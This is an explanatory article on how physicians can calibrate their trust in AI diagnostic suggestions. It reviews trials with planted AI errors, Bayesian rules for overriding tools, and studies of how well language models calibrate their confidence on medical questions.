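Warnings can alert physicians to be careful without adding to their medical knowledge. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomised trial, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. As in the 2025 ChatGPT-4o trial, the researchers had deliberately put serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

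As a general warning, physicians in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Each recommendation also came with its own numerical accuracy rating and traffic-light colour, based on the average assessment by three language models from different families. The control group saw the same recommendations without these warnings.

The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can only raise or lower physicians' trust in the recommendations overall. A high figure may even do harm in an experiment where half the recommendations are wrong, because it would encourage physicians to trust them. The colours can improve calibration more, because if red appears mostly on wrong recommendations, physicians can become less confident in those without losing confidence in the rest.

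Planted errors probably make the colours look more effective than they would be in practice. The other language models are not especially likely to share an error that a researcher inserted, but when ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar data may make the same one and rate it highly. A physician would then see a reassuring colour on a wrong diagnosis, which could leave her more overconfident than if she had seen no colour.

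The trial's main hypothesis concerns accuracy, measured broadly as a diagnostic reasoning score on the cases with flawed recommendations. The researchers also expected less experienced physicians to benefit more. None of their hypotheses concerns confidence, and a better reasoning score alone can't show that calibration improved. A physician who sees a red light may reject a wrong diagnosis and be rightly confident in her own, or she may replace it with another wrong diagnosis and feel sure of it because she heeded the warning. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers would have to ask how sure she was of her final answer, including in cases where a correct recommendation carried a red light.

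### Showing the tool's uncertainty

A tool can also show how uncertain its prediction is. "Aortic dissection, 35%" looks precise, but adding a 95% interval from 10% to 65% gives a physician reason to rely more on her own judgement. This helps only if the interval tends to be wide when the prediction is wrong.

UCSF's registered trial *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* would test such intervals, but it had not begun recruiting as of May 2026. The researchers plan to enrol 100 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who will each review eight vignettes of patients with chest pain or shortness of breath. For each patient, they will give a probability for each of five diagnoses, see a simulated AI prediction and then revise their probabilities. Half of the predictions will be deliberately misleading.

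The trial combines two features, each either present or absent, which makes four versions of the display. One feature is the 95% interval. The other is Bayesian updating, a way of combining a starting probability, presumably the clinician's own, with the evidence from the AI:

Odds after the prediction = odds before the prediction × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the AI's evidence favours a diagnosis. Suppose it is 10 for aortic dissection. A physician who initially gives dissection a 5% chance has odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying by 10 gives 50 to 95, or a probability of about 34%. A colleague who starts at 20% would see about 71%, whereas a standard display would show both physicians the same number.

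Updating the physician's own estimate makes use of what she already knows, but it also preserves her miscalibration. If she is so sure of acute coronary syndrome that she gives dissection only a 1% chance, the same evidence raises it to just 9%. The display would then seem to support her overconfidence, even though the 9% was partly calculated from her own estimate. A standard prediction of 35% would conflict with her estimate more obviously.

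UCSF says the main analysis will examine diagnostic accuracy. The researchers will also examine confidence and how well clinicians recover from misleading predictions. They could calculate calibration from the probabilities, though it isn't a stated aim. They could also track a clinician's confidence in her initial diagnosis after she abandons it, if it is one of the five diagnoses.

If 100 participants each saw four misleading predictions, the trial would produce 400 answers after misleading advice. If participants switched from right to wrong answers as often as the GPs did with the fictitious AI, about 96 answers would change this way. That would be enough to estimate the average change in confidence to within about 4 points, again assuming a standard deviation of 20 points. The trial has no second-look control, but the four displays can still be compared because participants get a second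 look with all of them.

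## When to accept a suggestion and when to override it

When a clinician and a tool reach different diagnoses, the clinician should choose the one more likely to be correct for that patient, given the disagreement. At least one diagnosis must be wrong, so the disagreement should lower her confidence in her own, sometimes enough to make the tool's diagnosis the better choice.

Clinicians need a rule for accepting or overriding a suggestion only when they disagree with it. If the clinician and the system name the same diagnosis, any sensible way of combining the two diagnoses will return that one. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) includes this condition in its formal analysis.

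To apply the rule, a clinician needs to know three things:

- how often she is right about patients like this one when she feels as sure as she did before seeing the suggestion
- how often the tool is right about patients like this one
- how much their mistakes overlap, which depends partly on whether the tool has seen her diagnosis

### What disagreement should do to confidence

Suppose the man with chest pain has either acute coronary syndrome, which the physician favours, or an aortic dissection, which the tool suggests. The physician is right about 70% of such patients and the tool about 80%, and their errors are independent.

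Of 100 such patients, she is right about 70 and wrong about 30. The tool is wrong about 20% of the 70, or 14 patients, and right about 80% of the 30, or 24 patients. They therefore disagree about 38 patients, and she is right about 14 of them. When the tool disagrees with her, her confidence in her diagnosis should fall from 70% to about 37%, so she should switch to the tool's.

The general formula uses the same letters as the one for agreement. Her chance of being right is *c*, and the tool agrees with a share *r* of her right diagnoses and a share *w* of her wrong ones:

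Chance of being right, given disagreement = *c*(1 − *r*) / (*c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *w*))

If the same physician believes she is right 90% of the time, she will expect to be right in 18 disagreements and wrong in 8, so she estimates a 69% chance that she is right and keeps her diagnosis. An underconfident expert makes the reverse error. She is right 90% of the time but believes the figure is 70%, so she estimates a 37% chance and gives up a diagnosis that has a 69% chance of being right.

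| | Calibrated physician | Overconfident physician | Underconfident expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Believes she is right | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Chance she calculates after disagreement | 37% | 69% | 37% |
| True chance after disagreement | 37% | 37% | 69% |
| What she does | Switches | Keeps | Switches |
| Right diagnoses per 100 patients | 80 | 70 | 80 |

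For every 100 patients, the overconfident physician misses ten correct diagnoses that she could have got from the tool, and the expert loses ten that she had already made herself.

Even a justified switch should leave the physician less confident than she was at the start. The calibrated physician began with 70% confidence in acute coronary syndrome and ends with 63% in dissection. With more than two plausible diagnoses, her final confidence should be lower, because she and the tool may both be wrong in different ways. If their wrong answers never matched, they would disagree about 44 patients, and the tool would be right about only 24 of them (55%).

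Clinicians also can't decide what to do next from the more likely diagnosis alone. Even if the overconfident physician keeps her diagnosis, she should put the chance of dissection at 31%, which is ample reason to scan the aorta before she gives clot-preventing drugs. Overriding the suggestion is far more dangerous if she dismisses it and stays 90% confident in her own diagnosis.

### Doing better than the tool alone

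If the physician had a 70% chance of being right about every patient, she could do no better than accept the tool's suggestion every time. To be more accurate than the tool, she has to know which of her diagnoses are more likely to be right than the tool's.

Suppose a clinician is right about 90% of one half of her patients and 50% of the other half, and her confidence matches. When she and the tool disagree, she keeps her diagnosis in the first half and accepts the tool's in the second, where it is right about 80% of the time. She is then right about 85% of all patients, more than either she or the tool would be alone. If she instead feels 85% sure of every diagnosis, she overrides the tool every time and is right about 70% of them. Her accuracy and the tool's are the same in both cases, so the 15-point difference comes entirely from her confidence.

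*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the final accuracy of a person who takes advice selectively. If *h* is the person's accuracy, *t* the tool's, *H* the share of right suggestions she follows when she was wrong, and *F* the share of wrong suggestions she follows when she was right:

Final accuracy = *ht* + *h*(1 − *t*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *h*)*tH*

With the tool's help, the physician with 70% accuracy and the tool with 80% will correctly diagnose 56 + 14(1 − *F*) + 24*H* of every 100 patients, where *F* is the share of wrong suggestions she follows and *H* is the share of helpful ones. Suppose she follows half of the wrong suggestions, about the share that GPs followed when shown a fictitious AI's advice on skin lesions. She must then follow more than 29% of the helpful suggestions to beat her own accuracy, and more than 71% to beat the tool's.

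### Shared errors and unusual patients

Shared errors affect disagreements less obviously than they affect agreement. The earlier tool repeats 18 of the physician's 30 mistakes and is right 68% of the time. Its diagnosis differs from hers for 26 patients, and she is right about 14 of them, or 54%, so keeping her diagnosis is the slightly better choice. The version that repeats as many of her mistakes but is right 80% of the time differs from her on only 14 patients, and she is right about just 2 of them.

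In both cases, when the clinician and the tool disagree, the more accurate of the two is right more often. This always holds, because the number of patients only the tool diagnoses correctly, minus the number only she diagnoses correctly, equals the difference between their total correct diagnoses. That difference is 24 − 14 = 10 for the independent tool and 12 − 2 = 10 for the second tool in the last paragraph. The overlap affects how sure she should be after a disagreement, but to choose between the two diagnoses she only needs to know who is more accurate about patients like this one.

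A physician can be misled if she treats the AI's opinion as independent of her own when both rest on some of the same evidence, because she then counts that evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this mistake, called correlation neglect. Radiologists appear to make it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists treated AI predictions as independent of their own information and also gave the predictions too little weight. On average, AI predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance, but extra information about the patient did. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, assigning each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone is usually better than having a radiologist use AI.

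The tool's 80% accuracy is an average, so an unusual patient can reverse the choice. If the tool is right about only 40% of patients with this man's combination of symptoms, and the physician is still right about 70%, she is right in 42 of 54 disagreements (78%) and should keep her diagnosis. However, a presentation that makes the tool less accurate may also make her less accurate. If her accuracy drops to 30%, the tool is again the better choice, although neither deserves much confidence.

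Misjudging the tool leads to the same mistakes as misjudging oneself. A physician who correctly puts her own accuracy at 70% but thinks the tool is right only 60% of the time will be 61% confident in her diagnosis after a disagreement and wrongly keep it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models errors in both directions and notes that they are easy to make because AI performance varies so much from case to case. In another economic model, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), users gain most from knowing where an AI is unreliable when they can easily detect and avoid its weak areas.

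### Asking physicians to judge the tool

A Japanese experiment tested whether physicians diagnose better when they stop to consider whether the tool is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians 20 written cases based on real patients. Each case included a medical history and a list of ten possible diagnoses, both from AI Monshin, a program that questions patients on a tablet in the waiting room. The list contained the right diagnosis in half the cases. The physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Ten of them, chosen at random, also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the program's list.

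These ten judged the list correctly in 123 of 200 answers (61.5%), where guessing would have given about 50%. They were much better at recognising good lists than bad ones:

| | List contained the diagnosis | List did not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician judged correctly | 87 | 36 |
| Physician judged wrongly | 13 | 64 |

They said yes in 151 of the 200 answers, so a general readiness to trust the program explains much of their success with good lists.

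Physicians made the right diagnosis in 54.5% of cases when they judged the tool's list correctly, but in only 20.8% when they misjudged it. Correct judgment of the list was associated with almost six times the odds of a right diagnosis, after adjusting for how common and typical the disease was and for the physician's sex and experience. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that physicians might diagnose better if they could judge the tool more precisely.

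The association doesn't support that conclusion well, because a list that contains the right diagnosis makes it easier both to judge the list and to diagnose the patient. A physician who usually says yes will judge such a list correctly, and she also has the answer in front of her. The statistical adjustment did not account for whether the list contained the right diagnosis. If physicians diagnosed 73% of patients correctly with lists that did and 10% with lists that didn't, regardless of how they judged the list, that would produce the entire difference between 54.5% and 20.8%. A less extreme split of 60% and 23% would produce about 20 of the 34 percentage points.

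A correct diagnosis can also be the cause, rather than the result, of judging the tool correctly. A physician who recognises shingles and can't find it on the tool's list knows that the list is wrong, but a colleague who doesn't recognise shingles can't check the list this way.

Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids both problems, and it shows no benefit. Physicians who judged the lists got 41.5% of the cases right, against 46% in the control group. The difference could be due to chance because there were so few physicians, and the confidence interval runs from about 13 points worse to 4 points better. The control group may also have assessed the lists without being asked to.

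Judging every list may have increased physicians' trust in the program. Physicians who had judged the lists later estimated its accuracy at 72.5%, while the control group estimated 45%. The true figure was 50%. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance. (The paper's abstract calls these estimates means, but they fit the reported ratings only if they are medians.) The physicians received no feedback on their judgments and no information about the program's accuracy, so they had little basis for calibrating their trust.

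### Whether calibrated people gain more from AI

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, the economists Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) examined how much it helps to know one's own accuracy. They had 732 online participants look at 160 photographs of faces and estimate the probability that each person was over 21. A random two-thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers told them that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best, so they mainly had to work out how good they were themselves.

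The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from a baseline of 65.5%. Among people of similar ability, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more. Calibration that was one standard deviation better was associated with an extra 1.4 points, about a fifth of the total effect. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. Even so, 68% of the assisted participants did worse than they would have by just copying the AI.

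The results fit the chest-pain example of overconfidence and underconfidence. More confident participants did relatively badly on photographs where the AI was right, presumably because they overrode it, while less confident participants did relatively badly where it was wrong.

However, almost 80% of the participants were overconfident, so among people of equal ability, better calibration mostly meant lower confidence. Because the AI was more accurate than 94% of the participants, deferring to it more would usually have helped them, whether or not they judged their own ability well. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the benefit of better calibration from the benefit of lower confidence when the adviser is very good.

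Martin, who co-wrote that study, looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists, using data from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The radiologists were right in 90.1% of their assessments without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.49 percentage points from AI (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.93). That is only about one more correct assessment in 200, but it is almost as large as the average gain from AI.

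The association with calibration disappeared when the analysis left out accuracy. The published coefficients imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between calibration and accuracy, so the better-calibrated radiologists were mostly also the more accurate ones. More accurate radiologists had less to gain, which cancelled out the effect of better calibration.

The result is fragile because Martin did not preregister the analysis and the association lost significance in several of his checks, including one that gave every radiologist equal weight (p = 0.054), although its direction stayed the same. The association was strongest among 35 radiologists who received the AI's predictions while reviewing the same X-rays a second time, so calibrated radiologists may simply benefit more from a second look.

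Unlike those two studies, *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) changed participants' calibration. Participants who received help calibrating their self-confidence were more likely to side with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. Their final accuracy exceeded both the AI's 75% and their own initial accuracy, while participants without this help did not outperform the AI. But the calibrated participants were already 78% accurate before they saw the AI's answer, so better use of advice explains only part of their advantage. The participants were not clinicians making diagnoses, and the experiment with medical interns suggests that feedback does little to improve calibration on difficult cases.

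### Whether the tool's stated confidence can decide

A tool could make the decision easier by reporting its confidence in each suggestion. Suppose the tool with 80% accuracy gives 95% confidence for half of its suggestions and 65% for the rest, and these figures match how often it is right. When it contradicts the physician with 95% confidence, her own chance of being right falls from 70% to 11%, and she should switch. When it contradicts her with 65% confidence, she is still 56% likely to be right and should keep her diagnosis. By choosing the diagnosis with the higher confidence, she would be right about 82.5% of her patients, compared with 80% if she always accepted the tool's suggestion.

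This works only if the tool's confidence has good resolution as well as good calibration. If the tool attached "80%" to every suggestion, she couldn't use that number to judge whether its suggestion for the man with chest pain was more reliable than any other.

Some language models are fairly well calibrated on average. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Expected calibration error, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to almost 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but the fifth best calibrated. The error also varied by specialty, from 4 points for skin questions to 14 for social and preventive medicine,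 so a physician can't assume that a model is equally reliable in every field.

Results were much worse for skin photographs. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, tested three cheap to mid-priced models on 318 cases that dermatologists had also assessed. Of the diagnoses that the best model rated 5 out of 5 for confidence, 67% had also been listed by at least one dermatologist. For the worst model, the figure was 47%. The models' confidence in their leading diagnosis averaged just over 4 and hardly varied. Its correlation with the dermatologists' confidence in the same case was only 0.05 to 0.18, so the models' ratings usually didn't drop when the dermatologists were less sure. The study compared the models with dermatologists' opinions, which often differed, rather than with confirmed diagnoses.

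Older models did even worse on children's wrist X-rays. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90% for 99.4% of the images. GPT-4o's average confidence was higher for wrong answers (65%) than for right ones (56%).

Training can improve a model's confidence ratings, but it may improve their calibration more than their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for producing confidence ratings on two small models that answer questions about medical images. On one benchmark, a prompting method reduced one model's calibration error to 5 points, but a right answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one only 69% of the time. The paper's own training method left a larger error of 18 points but raised that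 figure to 93%, which would help a physician far more when they disagree with the model. On the hardest benchmark, where the models got fewer than a quarter of the questions right, no method's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

Models can also stay confident when the right answer isn't among the options. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, removed the correct option from medical questions and offered "insufficient information" instead. Some models kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence. Models differed greatly, and on the unaltered questions GPT-5 was slightly underconfident while GPT-4o was overconfident. Newer and more expensive models may well do better on all of these tests, but a physician would need evidence of how the model she uses performs on cases like hers.

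Even accurate probabilities may not lead people to better decisions. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed laypeople a program's probabilities for rain or loan repayment. People's decisions moved closer to the predictions only when the researchers both calibrated the probabilities and exaggerated them to offset people's tendency to underrate high probabilities and overrate low ones.

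An AI that understated its confidence worked better for teaching people to judge their own accuracy. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous, and practiced with an AI that was right 94% of the time. Only those who saw the AI's original, overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated when they later worked without it. A version whose confidence matched its accuracy brought no improvement. The AI probabilities that best support a decision about a current patient may therefore differ from those that best train a physician's judgment.

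### Findings that separate the two diagnoses

A physician who can't rely on her own certainty or the tool's can still look for evidence that distinguishes the two diagnoses. Sakamoto and colleagues suspect that asking whether a whole list is right may be as ineffective as asking physicians to recheck their own diagnosis. They point to earlier research in which asking more specifically where the inconsistencies are did help. For the man with chest pain, the physician would ask which of his findings acute coronary syndrome doesn't explain, then the same about dissection.

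Findings that fit both diagnoses don't help the physician choose between them, however striking they are. Severe chest pain may make her feel sure of acute coronary syndrome, but a dissection causes it too. A difference in blood pressure between the arms is more useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that it occurs in 40% of patients with a dissection and 5% of those with acute coronary syndrome. After the disagreement, the physician should put the chance of dissection at 63%. If she then finds a difference between the arms, the odds rise eightfold and the probability reaches 93%.

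She should count such a finding only once. If the tool suggested dissection because the blood pressure difference was already in the notes, the suggestion includes that evidence, and adding it again would make her overconfident in the new diagnosis. She should therefore check what information the tool received. If it did not receive the blood pressure readings, its suggestion is based on less information than she has, and she has a specific reason to override it if the readings point the other way.

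The absence of a finding is often weaker evidence than its presence. If the man's blood pressure is the same in both arms, the chance of dissection falls only from 63% to about 52%, because in this example most patients with a dissection have no difference between their arms. The two diagnoses are then almost equally likely, and the physician needs a scan of the aorta before she treats him for either.
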